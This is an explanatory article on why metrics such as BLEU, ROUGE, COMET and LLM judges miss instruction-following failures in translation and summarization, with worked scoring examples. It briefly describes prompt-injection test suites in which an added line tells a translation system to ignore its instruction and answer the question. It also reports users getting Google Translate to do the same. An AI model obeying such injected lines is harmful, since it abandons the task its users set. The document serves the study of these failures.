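# Why standard quality metrics miss instruction-following failures in generation tasks

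## What quality scores are given to look at

Automatic quality metrics are programs that score machine-written text, such as translations or summaries. Researchers rely on them because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), which describes a tool for collecting such ratings, found that 55 of 82 translation papers from 2025 reported no human evaluation. A conventional translation system can only translate, so a metric for it only has to measure how good the translation is. But a large language model (LLM) takes its task from an instruction in ordinary language, and it can get the task wrong while writing good prose.

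Suppose a user asks for a German translation of the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Three models return three different texts:

- "Welches ist der Hauptstadt in Australien?", a clumsy translation with a wrong article and an odd preposition
- "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra.", a correct answer to the question, in fluent German
- "Wat is de hoofdstad van Australië?", a good translation into Dutch

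Only the clumsy translation does what the user wanted. The German answer is a familiar mistake. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) deliberately provokes it by placing a line before each question that tells the system to ignore the translation instruction and answer the question instead.

The English question is the *source*, the text the model has to work on. "Translate this into German" is the *instruction*. The *output* is what the model returns. A *reference* is a sample answer to compare the output with, usually written by a human translator. Here it might be "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?" In summarization, the source is the article and the reference is somebody's summary of it. An open-ended request, such as one for a short poem about rain, may have no source or reference, so the instruction is the only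 statement of what the output should be.

### Three families of score

Overlap metrics count the words or characters that an output shares with a reference. Translation usually uses BLEU and chrF, and summarization uses ROUGE. These metrics take only the output and the reference as input, so BLEU would score the Canberra sentence without the English question. They take little compute, and they are still useful where newer metrics may be unreliable. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the entries to that year's competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the main annual contest in the field. For translation into Bhojpuri and Maasai, it used only a variant of chrF, because nobody knew whether the other metrics were reliable in those languages.

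Learned metrics are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. The best known in translation is COMET. Reference-based metrics had traditionally ignored the source, but Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) added it in *COMET*, so the network receives the source, output and reference together. COMET also has a reference-free version, which *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes as the same kind of model with the reference left out of the input. Researchers call this quality estimation, and it is convenient because it works on new texts that have no reference.

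An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an output or to choose the better of two. Whoever writes the prompt decides what inputs the judge gets.

| Score | Source | Reference | Output | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap metrics (BLEU, chrF, ROUGE) | no | yes | yes | no |
| COMET, reference-based | yes | yes | yes | no |
| COMET, reference-free | yes | no | yes | no |
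| LLM judge | if the prompt includes it | if the prompt includes it | yes | if the prompt includes it |

The last column is the important one for the Canberra sentence. Of these scorers, only the judge normally receives the instruction, and whether it does depends on the prompt. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) prints the whole prompt used to have a judge choose between pairs of candidate translations. It contains the names of the source and target languages, the source text, the two candidates, and a one-line rubric for choosing the one that is more accurate and more natural in the target language. Another passage quotes the task instruction and asks the judge to weigh how faithfully each candidate follows it, but the program inserts that passage only when the instruction is non-trivial. A plain "Translate from X to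 Y" does not count, because the language names are already in the prompt.

With that prompt, the judge would get no separate instruction for the Australian question. It would have to infer the task from the language names and the wording of the prompt, which introduces both candidates as translations, though the German answer is not one. A capable judge may well spot the problem anyway, since it is also given the English question, but the prompt contains no instruction to check.

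The target language shows how much a metric's inputs matter. Reference-free COMET receives only the English question and the Dutch translation, so nothing in its input indicates that the user wanted German. Zouhar and colleagues left it out of their test of wrong-language outputs for this reason. In the 2025 ranking, Kocmi and colleagues noted the known pitfall that multilingual reference-free metrics can overrate fluent text in the wrong language. They expected their LLM judges to make this error less often because the judges' prompt named the target language.

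A reference helps because it indirectly conveys part of the instruction. The reference for the Australian question is in German, so a metric that compares the Dutch output with it has at least some evidence of a mismatch. The same holds for finer instructions. If the user asked for an informal tone and the reference translator complied, the reference will use "du" where a formal translation uses "Sie". But a reference shows only one way of complying, and it doesn't mark which of its features the instruction required and which the translator chose. An overlap metric counts a "Sie" that breaks an explicit instruction as a mismatched word, just as it does a harmless synonym.

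### Adequacy, fluency and the unit of scoring

Translation researchers have long divided quality into adequacy and fluency. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) defines adequacy as the preservation of the original meaning and fluency as the grammaticality of the translated text. The first WMT competitions, in 2006 and 2007, used the two as separate official scores. Most later rating methods combine them into one number, but they can still be separated. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) sorts the errors that professional annotators marked in WMT translations into adequacy errors and fluency errors, and treats the sum as the overall human score. It excludes the rare errors that fit neither group and reports that this makes a negligible difference.

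The clumsy translation scores high on adequacy and low on fluency, because it keeps the meaning but gets the grammar wrong. The German answer is perfectly fluent, but its adequacy is harder to judge, since it keeps the country and the capital but turns a question into a statement and adds a city that the source never mentions. The Dutch output keeps all of the meaning and reads well to someone who knows Dutch. Adequacy therefore captures some of what is wrong with the German answer, but only as a loss of meaning. Neither scale separately measures whether the system did the task it was given.

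Scores also differ in how much text they cover. At the *segment level*, a metric scores one output. A segment in WMT data was normally a sentence up to 2024, but since 2025 it has been closer to a paragraph, with the 2025 segments running to about 100 words. At the *system level*, a metric scores a whole translation system. Kocmi and colleagues computed this score in the usual way, by averaging the segment scores over the test set.

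Averaging can hide rare failures. Suppose a system's outputs all score 85 out of 100, except that one in every hundred is an answer instead of a translation. If the metric gives that output zero, the system's average falls to 84.15. If the metric gives it 60 because the German is good, the average falls only to 84.75. In the 2025 ranking for English to Czech, neighbouring systems near the top sometimes differed by less than a point on one of the LLM judges, so a drop of 0.85 could move a system down a place. A drop of 0.25 would be much easier to miss. In either case, a reader couldn't tell from the average whether the system had failed completely on a few outputs or translated slightly worse throughout.

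### The human ratings underneath

Human ratings are the ground truth for all of these scores. Researchers train learned metrics on these ratings and judge metrics of every family by how well they agree with the ratings. Most of the rating data in translation comes from three methods.

In *direct assessment* (DA), a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100. The method is quick, and Zouhar and colleagues note that it remains the largest source of training data for learned metrics. However, Kocmi and colleagues point out that its scores tend to reflect fluency more than adequacy.

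Under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), trained experts mark each faulty stretch of text, assign it to a category such as accuracy or style, and grade it as minor or major. A common scoring formula subtracts five points for every major error and one for every minor error.

*Error span annotation* (ESA) is a cheaper compromise that Kocmi and colleagues proposed in 2024. Raters mark each error as minor or major, without labeling its type, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible.

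On the ESA scale, 0 means that no meaning survives, 33 that some does, 66 that most does with few grammar mistakes, and 100 that both meaning and grammar are perfect. A tutorial shows raters how to apply the scale, using a German sentence about a dog that ran outside. "The dog walked outside" should get 80, while "The dog stayed inside", which is faultless English, should get 20. Raters trained this way will presumably also give a low score to an output that fluently answers a question instead of translating it, since it too reads well but says the wrong thing. A metric trained on such ratings won't necessarily do the same, because that depends on what its training data contained.

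WMT has since moved to a contrastive form of ESA, where raters see several translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, found that showing three translations at a time cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and increased agreement between raters. Their scale is more detailed than the original, but its descriptions still cover how much meaning comes across, how natural the text is and how much repair it needs, and do not mention instructions.

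In its call for translation systems, WMT (2026) announced that each sample would come with additional instructions, such as to use a formal voice, follow a glossary or keep a JSON file valid, and that failing to follow them would count as a translation error. Replying to a participant on the organisers' mailing list, Kocmi (2026) added in *Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites* that the human raters would see the same instructions and treat a failure to follow them like any other translation error. *In the Blind* (2026), by a team that worked with the released test data, accordingly describes the instruction as part of the graded task.

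In the parallel competition for metrics, WMT (2026) uses the contrastive ESA ratings as the gold standard, so metrics must now predict ratings that partly reflect whether raters thought a translation followed its instruction. The test file has fields for each item's source, reference, outputs, and extras such as screenshots or video, but none for the instruction. The organisers keep the instructions in separate metadata, which they encourage entrants to use. An entrant with an LLM judge can paste the instruction into the prompt, but BLEU and COMET-22, both planned baselines, cannot take it as input.

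### Side effects on the text

One drawback of automatic metrics, according to the survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023), is that they rely on superficial patterns in the text and do not reflect how well a response satisfies the instruction. This is fair in general, but it leaves open how serious the problem is for a given metric and kind of mistake. A score computed without the instruction can still register a failure indirectly, if the failure has side effects on the text that show up in a comparison with the source or the reference.

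Instruction-following failures sometimes lower a quality score sharply. The Dutch translation shares no whole word with the German reference, so a count of shared words would give it zero. It deserves that score, although the count contains no information about which language the user requested. The German answer shares five of the reference's six words, four of them in a row, while the clumsy translation shares three. On this short sentence, the count puts the German answer, which did the wrong task, well ahead of the clumsy translation, the only output that did the right one. A longer question, or an answer in different words, could easily reverse the order.

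Breaking an instruction about tone may change the text even less. If the user asked for "du" and the model wrote "Sie", a pronoun and a verb ending may be the only differences in an otherwise correct paragraph. Whether a metric detects a failure therefore depends on whether the failure's side effects are large enough to change the score.

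## Doing the wrong task, and how it differs from doing the task badly

A *wrong-task output* performs a different task from the one the user requested, however well or badly it is written. If a user asks for a German translation of "What is the capital of Australia?", then "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra" is a wrong-task output because it answers the question instead of translating it. It would still be one if it named Sydney or contained three spelling mistakes. "Welches ist der Hauptstadt in Australien?" does the right task badly, because it is a translation but a clumsy one.

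Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, made the same distinction. They counted an output as successful if it showed signs of translating the question into the target language, even badly, and as failed if it answered the question, in either language and whether or not the answer was true.

One can apply the definition informally by hiding the instruction and guessing it from the source and the output. Given the English question and the Canberra sentence, most people would guess "Answer this in German". Given the question and the clumsy German, they would guess "Translate this into German". If the best guess is not the task the user set, the response is a wrong-task output. The guesser needs to see the source because "Dabei kann ich Ihnen leider nicht helfen" ("Unfortunately, I can't help you with that") is a refusal if the source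 is a recipe, but a good translation if the source is a line from a call-centre script.

### Mistranslation, hallucination, constraint violation and adaptation

Several other kinds of output also depart from what a reference translator would write. The Australian question can illustrate all of them.

| Output | Added instruction | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Österreich?" | none | mistranslation (it asks about Austria) |
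| "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien, der Heimat meiner Großmutter?" | none | hallucination (it invents a grandmother) |
| "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?" | use capital letters throughout | constraint violation |
| "Weißt du, wie die Hauptstadt von Australien heißt?" | make it suit a quiz for small children | legitimate adaptation |
| "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra." | none | wrong-task output |

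Hallucination is the hardest of these to distinguish from doing the wrong task. In translation, it means content with no basis in the source. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes several types in translations into English from languages with very little training data, such as Dinka and Kanuri. Some outputs were translations with invented material added, which is still the right task. Others were random text, or text on the right topic that was otherwise unrelated to the sentence. These also fail to translate the source, but the likely cause is different from when a model answers a question instead of translating it. A model that answers the question correctly has understood it and used it for the wrong purpose, whereas one that produces random text from a Dinka sentence has probably not understood the sentence, so a clearer instruction is unlikely to help.

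Researchers often group doing the wrong task with doing the task badly. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which explains how to adapt an English test for AI agents to other languages, lists under hallucination a case where the translating model answered the test question ("Honolulu, Quincy") while translating it. Grouping them does little harm in scoring, since both kinds of output are useless as translations, but it matters more for anyone trying to fix the model.

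A model that violates a constraint still does the task it was given. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested whether LLMs can adapt a translation to its audience and purpose. Native speakers rated some of the translations for meaning and for fit with the instruction. One rater gave a Khmer translation 100 for meaning and 50 for fit, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

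The line between a task and its constraints is partly a convention. "Translate this into informal German" could be one task, or it could be translation with two constraints, German and informal. Translation researchers generally treat the target language as part of the task. Merx and colleagues, for example, instructed their LLM judge to flag any output that is "not a translation at all", and listed the wrong language as one reason to do so. This is sensible, because someone who reads only German can use a German text that is too formal but not a Dutch one.

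An adaptation can change a text a lot and still be what the user wanted. In an example from Merx and colleagues, a model was asked to translate "I am glad that you agree" as a casual, sarcastic message between two friends. It wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", roughly "Oh, great, so you agree after all". Without the instruction, the "oh" and the "after all" would look like additions. They cite Skopos theory, a school of translation studies which holds that a translation's adequacy depends on its intended function, not on a universal standard of correctness. On that view, telling an adaptation from an error requires knowing what the user asked for.

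### The forms it takes

The most striking form of doing the wrong task is answering the source text instead of translating it. This can happen with instructions as well as questions. A model asked to translate "List five uses for vinegar" may list five uses instead.

Writing in the wrong language is better documented. Researchers call it *off-target translation*, and *OLA* (2026) places it within a broader problem called language confusion, where a model slips into an undesired language for a whole response, a sentence or a single word. Only the larger slips amount to doing the wrong task, since one stray English word in a German paragraph is an ordinary translation error.

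A model that writes in the wrong language often picks a related or better-supported one. Merx and colleagues found Indonesian where they had asked for Javanese. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that TowerInstruct, an LLM built for translation, tended to write in other languages when asked to translate Czech into Ukrainian, a pair it supports poorly. Badly misspelled prompts made output in the wrong language more common for every model and language pair in that experiment.

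A model can also copy the source. In *ChiKhaPo*, Chang and Bafna (2025) tested six older open models on translating words and sentences in thousands of languages. Asked for the Yagaria word for "hill", one model returned "hill". Asked for the Gane word for "road", another returned "path", an English synonym instead of a translation. Copying is sometimes correct, as with "Berlin", which is spelled the same in German.

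Refusals and comments replace the requested text with text about it. Chang and Bafna found that models asked to translate a sentence often gave background on its topic instead. In preliminary tests for *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) also found that some models returned explanatory text rather than a translation in the target language.

Finally, a model may perform the right kind of operation on the wrong material. When Chang and Bafna asked for the meaning of one word in a sentence, a common error was to translate the entire sentence. Similarly, if a user asks for a summary of what the defence argued in an article about a trial, and the model summarizes the verdict, the summary may be accurate and readable but not what the user requested.

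### Hard cases

A translation with an explanatory note is the most common borderline case. *Prompting LLMs* (2025), a study of how to control translation length, found that models frequently added an explanation after the translation or embedded it in a longer text. Adding "output translation only" to the prompt substantially reduced the extra material, and the researchers also discarded everything after the first line break.

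That clean-up can serve as a practical test. If someone could delete part of the output and be left with the requested text, the model did the task and added something. The addition violates a constraint if the user asked for the translation alone. Otherwise it may be harmless or even welcome. If deleting the commentary leaves nothing, the model did the wrong task.

The test also covers an output that translates the question and then answers it: "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien? Canberra." This is not a wrong-task output, because it contains the translation, but the added answer can still make it worthless. If the question came from a quiz or a benchmark, the translated version would include the answer.

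A refusal counts as not doing the task, even when the model gives a good reason. If a model declines to translate a threatening letter and explains why, the refusal may be justified, but the model has still not translated the letter. It is clearer to record that the model did not perform the task and to judge the refusal separately. The same applies to a sensible request for clarification.

Whether a free rendering for children counts as the wrong task depends on what the user requested and how free the rendering is. Merx and colleagues asked for a Javanese translation of the opening of a fairy tale in simple, evocative language for children, and the model produced a traditional storytelling opener. That is a translation, and it serves its purpose better than the flat version the same model wrote without the instruction. If the request hadn't mentioned children, the storytelling version would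 still be a translation, though the user might not like its style. If the model had instead shortened the tale to its main events and explained the moral, it would have written a retelling, which is the wrong task if the user asked for a translation. No sharp boundary separates a very free translation from a retelling, and reasonable raters will disagree about some texts.

### Competence and compliance

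When a model fails to translate a question, it may be unable to translate it, or it may be able to but do something else. An ordinary test score doesn't distinguish these cases. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) measured them separately in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, though on short-answer tasks, not translation.

In one experiment, models received the same items under two instructions. The standard instruction was to choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question, identify the sentiment of a text, or work out a sum. The non-standard instruction was to choose an incorrect option, give the opposite sentiment, or double the answer. Both sets of responses were scored against the original correct answers, so a high score under the non-standard instruction means that the model carried on with the usual task instead of the one it was given.

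Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR). If *y* is the correct answer to an item, it is the probability that the model gives *y* under the non-standard instruction, given that it gave *y* under the standard one:

IFFR = (items where the model gives *y* under both instructions) ÷ (items where it gives *y* under the standard instruction)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, it still picks the correct one on 60 of those 80 questions, and on 5 of the other 20. Its non-standard accuracy is 65%, and its IFFR is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. A weaker model answers only 40 questions correctly and, when told to choose a wrong option, picks the correct one on exactly the same 40. Its non-standard accuracy is lower, at 40%, so it seems to follow the instruction better. But it failed to follow the instruction on every question it could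 answer, so its IFFR is 100%. IFFR counts only the questions a model can answer, so a model gets no credit for wrong answers it would have given anyway.

Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with three wordings of each instruction. The sizes run from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters (B), the adjustable numbers that make up a model. These are the average percentages on RACE-Middle, a set of 1,436 reading-comprehension questions for schoolchildren:

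| Model size | Standard accuracy | Non-standard accuracy | IFFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.15 | 68.99 | 95.72 |
| 2B | 81.11 | 80.62 | 97.97 |
| 4B | 90.62 | 74.91 | 80.74 |
| 9B | 92.76 | 24.56 | 25.09 |
| 27B | 95.01 | 4.25 | 4.15 |

The 2B model got four in five questions right and almost completely ignored the instruction to get them wrong. You could not tell this from its standard accuracy alone. Results on the sentiment datasets were similar at the extremes, with an IFFR of 94 to 98% for the smallest model and 2 to 9% for the largest.

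Progress between those extremes was uneven. On a set of financial news sentences, the IFFR rose from 33% at 4B to 57% at 9B before falling to 2%. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 27B model had the highest standard accuracy but reverted to the original answer 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the 9B model. The wording of the instruction also made a large difference for the middle sizes.

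These results cover one model family and no open-ended writing, and the instructions were deliberately perverse, unlike "translate this question". For multiple choice and sentiment, the researchers looked only at which of the permitted answers the model favoured, so it could not refuse or comment. The IFFR also counts only one kind of failure. A model that returns 25 when asked to double 12 has not followed the instruction correctly, but its answer lowers the IFFR because it is not 12.

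Merx and colleagues provide more direct evidence that translation models can fail to use an ability they have. They had three sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model translate English sentences with and without a short instruction about audience and tone. They counted output in the wrong language, or no translation at all, as a critical failure. In Ukrainian, the 4B model's critical failure rate rose from 2.6% without the instruction to 16.5% with it. The sentences were the same, so a lack of Ukrainian can't explain the increase. They then trained a small add-on for the 4B model on Ukrainian translations that the 27B model had produced with instructions, and the 4B model's failure rate with instructions fell to zero. The same add-on cut the Javanese rate from 45.5% to 7.6%, although its training data contained no Javanese translations. Merx and colleagues conclude that the add-on mainly taught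 the model to follow the instruction, whatever the language.

### How often it happens

The failure rates reported for older models are high. Sun and Miceli-Barone gave six families of models, the newest of them Llama 2, ordinary factual questions to translate between English and German, French, Romanian or Russian. As a rough check that the models had translated the questions instead of answering them, they counted the outputs that ended with a question mark. Averaged over the models, 90 to 93% did when the translation was into English, but only 71 to 75% did when it was from English. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question in English is a stronger distraction because the models are best at English.

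Two of the model families translated only out of English, so the averages for the two directions are less comparable. But neither family translated Russian, and the gap for Russian was just as wide, at 90% into English and 71% out of it. Some of the remaining outputs were irrelevant text rather than answers. In the other direction, some Llama 2 models passed the check by repeating the English question.

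The best figures for 2026 come from Merx and colleagues, who tested 504 items in each of five languages: French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. An LLM judge flagged the critical failures. Depending on the language, the 4B model failed on 2.4 to 7.5% of outputs without added instructions and on 4.8 to 45.5% with them. The 12B and 27B models stayed under 0.6% in both conditions, or at most about three outputs per language.

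| Gemma 3 4B, critical failures | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Ukrainian | 2.6% | 16.5% |
| Javanese | 7.0% | 45.5% |

Merx and colleagues inspected the failures and found that most were in the wrong language or did not perform the task, for instance by responding to a question instead of translating it. They do not give separate rates for the two, so it is unclear how often the model did the wrong task.

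Small models don't necessarily fail often. Qwen3.5-4B had a critical failure rate of 0.2% in Indonesian without instructions and 0% with them. Failures can also be common in widely spoken languages. On a second test set, instructions lowered Gemma 3 4B's average rating for French by 57.6 points out of 100, a drop so large that many of the outputs were probably not French translations.

On ordinary text, the failure is now rare in larger models, at least in the languages tested. It is still common in some small models, especially when the prompt contains more than just a request to translate, and in languages with little training data. Larger systems can also fail this way. In February 2026, The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reported that users had got Google Translate to answer some questions instead of translating them.

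## Word overlap with a reference

BLEU and ROUGE compare the output with the reference and ignore the instruction. A model that answers a question instead of translating it therefore loses points only where its wording differs from the reference translation. How many points it loses depends on how the metric counts overlapping words.

### How the scores work

BLEU, which dates from 2002, splits the output into tokens, usually words and punctuation marks. It then collects the *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* tokens in a row. "Banned in Australia" is a 3-gram. For each *n* from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision:

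*p*ₙ = (n-grams in the output that match the reference) ÷ (all n-grams in the output)

An n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This rule, called clipping, stops a model from scoring well by repeating words. If the reference contains "Australia" once, the output "Australia Australia Australia" gets one match out of three.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

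BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the output's token count *c* is at least the reference's token count *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when the output is shorter. Without the penalty, an output of a few safe words could get a very high score. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

BLEU multiplies the n-gram precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero, which happens easily on a short sentence. With the reference "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?", the clumsy translation "Welches ist der Hauptstadt in Australien?" scores 0 because they share no 3-gram. The answer, "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra.", scores 43 if the program ignores capitalization. Otherwise it also scores 0, because its only matching 4-gram begins with "Die" and the reference has "die".

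Most software avoids these zeros by *smoothing*, which replaces them with small positive numbers. Zeros are also much rarer on a whole test set, because BLEU pools the counts from all the sentences before computing the precisions.

ROUGE is a family of scores designed for summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs. ROUGE-L looks for the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the output has *m* and the reference has *n*, then:

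precision *P* = *L* ÷ *m*

recall *R* = *L* ÷ *n*

ROUGE-L = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*) = 2*L* ÷ (*m* + *n*)

This is the F-score, which balances precision and recall. The original definition also allows weighting one more than the other, but the version above is the common one.

### An answer that scores like a translation

Sun and Miceli-Barone found BLEU too insensitive for their experiments on models that answer questions instead of translating them. They illustrated the problem with three English sentences:

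- Reference: "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?"
- Output that translates the question well: "What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness?"
- Output that answers it: "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive."

The reported BLEU is 23 for the translation and 39 for the answer. The sentences are short enough to check these scores by hand, but the result depends on how the program handles punctuation. Standard BLEU software treats the question mark as a separate token, which gives the reference 12 tokens. A simpler program that splits only on spaces gives 11, because it counts the final "offensive?" as one token.

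| | Translation, punctuation separate | Answer, punctuation separate | Translation, split on spaces | Answer, split on spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| Matching 2-grams | 6 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Matching 3-grams | 4 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Matching 4-grams | 2 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.913 | 0.819 | 0.905 | 0.801 |
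| BLEU | 44.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 38.9 |

Splitting on spaces gives the published score of 39 for the answer. Neither that method nor standard tokenization gives anything close to the published 23 for the translation, and ignoring capital letters makes no difference. The 23 may be a mistake, or it may come from a setting that the paper does not describe. Either way, the example is weaker than the published scores suggest. The answer scores about one point higher than the translation with standard tokenization and almost nine points lower with splitting on spaces, compared with the published lead of 16 points.

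Splitting on spaces lowers the answer's score because "offensive." and "offensive?" then count as different words, so no n-gram that includes them matches. If the program deletes punctuation, the answer again scores higher, by 50.5 to 47.5. Because the ranking changes with the treatment of punctuation, the score can't reliably detect that a model has done the wrong task.

The scores are so close because BLEU rewards long unbroken matches and has no penalty for answering the question instead of translating it. The answer changes the opening words, which make the sentence a question, and then repeats six consecutive words of the reference. The translation makes two harmless substitutions, "films" for "movies" and "offensiveness" for "being offensive", and each one breaks several n-grams. If it had used "movies", its standard BLEU would have been 74 instead of 44.

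ROUGE does a little better on this example, though it depends on the version. These scores leave out punctuation, as ROUGE software commonly does:

| | Translation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L, comparing word stems | 0.86 | 0.70 |

For ROUGE-L, the translation and the reference share eight words in order, "What are some" and then "still banned in Australia for". The translation has 10 words and the reference 11, so the score is 16 ÷ 21, or 0.76. The answer shares seven words in order, which gives 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70. It has "movies" and "are" in the opposite order from the reference, so only one of them counts.

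ROUGE-1 ignores word order and scores the answer higher than the translation. The last row uses an option that reduces words to their stems, so "offensiveness" matches "offensive", though "films" still doesn't match "movies". Stemming widens the gap in the translation's favour, but only because this translator happened to choose a word with the same stem.

### When the wrong task changes the words

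Overlap metrics are good at detecting that a model did the wrong task when its output shares few words with the reference. If a user asks for Russian and the model writes English, the output and the reference use different alphabets, so little can match except numerals and punctuation. An empty output scores zero. If the model is asked to translate a question into German and answers "Canberra" instead, it also scores zero. A refusal will usually score close to zero.

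A low BLEU score can expose a failure that a purpose-built check misses. The Llama 2 models that passed Sun and Miceli-Barone's question-mark check by repeating the English question had BLEU scores consistently below 10. Overlap is useful for flagging such failures, especially since it takes almost no compute.

When a model answers a question it was asked to translate, the mistake is hard to detect with an overlap metric if the answer repeats the question's wording, as answers from people and chatbots often do. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shares far more words with a translation of the question than "Canberra" does, so the metric scores the full sentence higher, even though both responses answer the question instead of translating it.

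A low score can also be a false alarm. Suppose a model translates the question about banned movies in exactly the reference's words, then adds a 22-word note on how Australia classifies films. Its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 11 ÷ (33 + 11), or 0.50, well below the answer's 0.70. Anyone who inspected the low-scoring outputs would find this one and could delete the note, but someone comparing only the scores would conclude that the answer was the better translation.

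### More references and larger test sets

BLEU can use several references, counting an n-gram if it matches any of them, and it was not designed to judge one sentence against one reference. Suppose a second translator had written "What are some films that are still banned in Australia for being offensive?" With both references, the standard BLEU of the translation rises from 44 to 55, while the answer stays at 45. The translation now correctly scores higher than the answer, by a noticeable margin.

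But a second reference can also help the answer. If the other translator had written "Which movies are still banned in Australia for being offensive?", the translation would score 48 and the answer 53. The answer gains a matching 2-gram, "movies are", and a smaller brevity penalty, because this reference is shorter. With more references, a good translation is more likely to match the wording of one of them, but an answer that shares the same words can still score well.

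Summarization researchers have tried using more references. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of summaries, using up to ten references per article, and found weak correlations.

Larger test sets also help. Whether a system's choice of "films" or "movies" matches the reference is luck on one sentence, but over hundreds of sentences the luck roughly evens out between systems. A system that answers many of the questions instead of translating them should then score lower. Results from Miceli-Barone and Sun show this to some extent. For the questions with an added line telling the system not to translate, a small GPT-4o model sorted the outputs into translations, answers and everything else.

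| Type of system | BLEU | Translations | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online translation services | 34.3 | 76% | 14% |
| LLMs fine-tuned for translation | 26.4 | 65% | 26% |
| General-purpose LLMs | 17.5 | 48% | 46% |
| Other competition entries | 16.5 | 40% | 22% |

BLEU ranks the four groups in the same order as their share of genuine translations, but this setup makes the failure easy to detect with BLEU. The reference translates the added line as well as the question, so a system that only answers the question will usually produce a much shorter text and lose points for its length too.

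The bottom two groups also have nearly the same BLEU score, but for different reasons. General-purpose LLMs answered almost half the questions instead of translating them, while the other entries more often produced something that was neither a translation nor an answer. A developer could not tell from BLEU alone which problem to fix.

The BLEU ranking reversed on a harder version of the test, in which the researchers formatted the input as JSON, a structured data format, and included an example of a question being answered. LLMs fine-tuned for translation still produced genuine translations 76% of the time, compared with 47% for general-purpose LLMs, but their average BLEU was lower, at 14.7 against 17.1. These averages are not strictly comparable because not every system covered every language pair. Still, they suggest that even average BLEU over a whole test set can be higher for the group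 that does the right task less often.

### ROUGE as a score for following instructions

ROUGE took on a second role when researchers began *instruction tuning*, which trains a model on many tasks, each described by a written instruction. They needed one score that worked for every task. Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 collection of more than 1,600 tasks, used ROUGE-L as its overall measure. Every task had text reference outputs, so the same program could score a translation, a headline or a label.

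This is a reasonable choice for tasks with very short answers. If the task is to label a review as positive or negative and the reference is "negative", "positive" scores 0, and so does almost any output that translates or continues the review instead. The main drawback is that a correct but wordy output loses points. "The review is negative" scores only 2 × 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.40. With longer outputs, the problem from the movie example returns, because an output that does the task and one that doesn't can share many words.

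Summaries are particularly exposed to this, since every summary of an article draws on the same people, places and events. Suppose a user asks what the defence argued in a report about a road accident trial:

- Reference: "The defence argued that the driver could not have seen the cyclist in the fog." 
- Summary of the verdict: "The court found that the driver could have seen the cyclist in the fog."
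- Summary of the defence: "Her lawyers said visibility was too poor for her to notice him."

The summary of the verdict has a ROUGE-L score of 0.83, while the summary of the defence scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. This example is deliberately extreme, and real summaries of the right topic normally share at least some names and key terms with the reference.

A small experiment by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gives a better idea of the typical size of the effect. They paired BBC articles with 100 specific requests, such as a timeline of the information about Ford in an article on an engine plant. They mostly studied LLM judges and did not compare ROUGE with their human ratings, but in a side study they had two models summarize the articles with and without the request and measured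 the overlap.

| ROUGE-2 between | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A summary written to the request and a generic one | 26.3 | 19.4 |
| Two summaries written to the same request | 38.1 | 43.2 |

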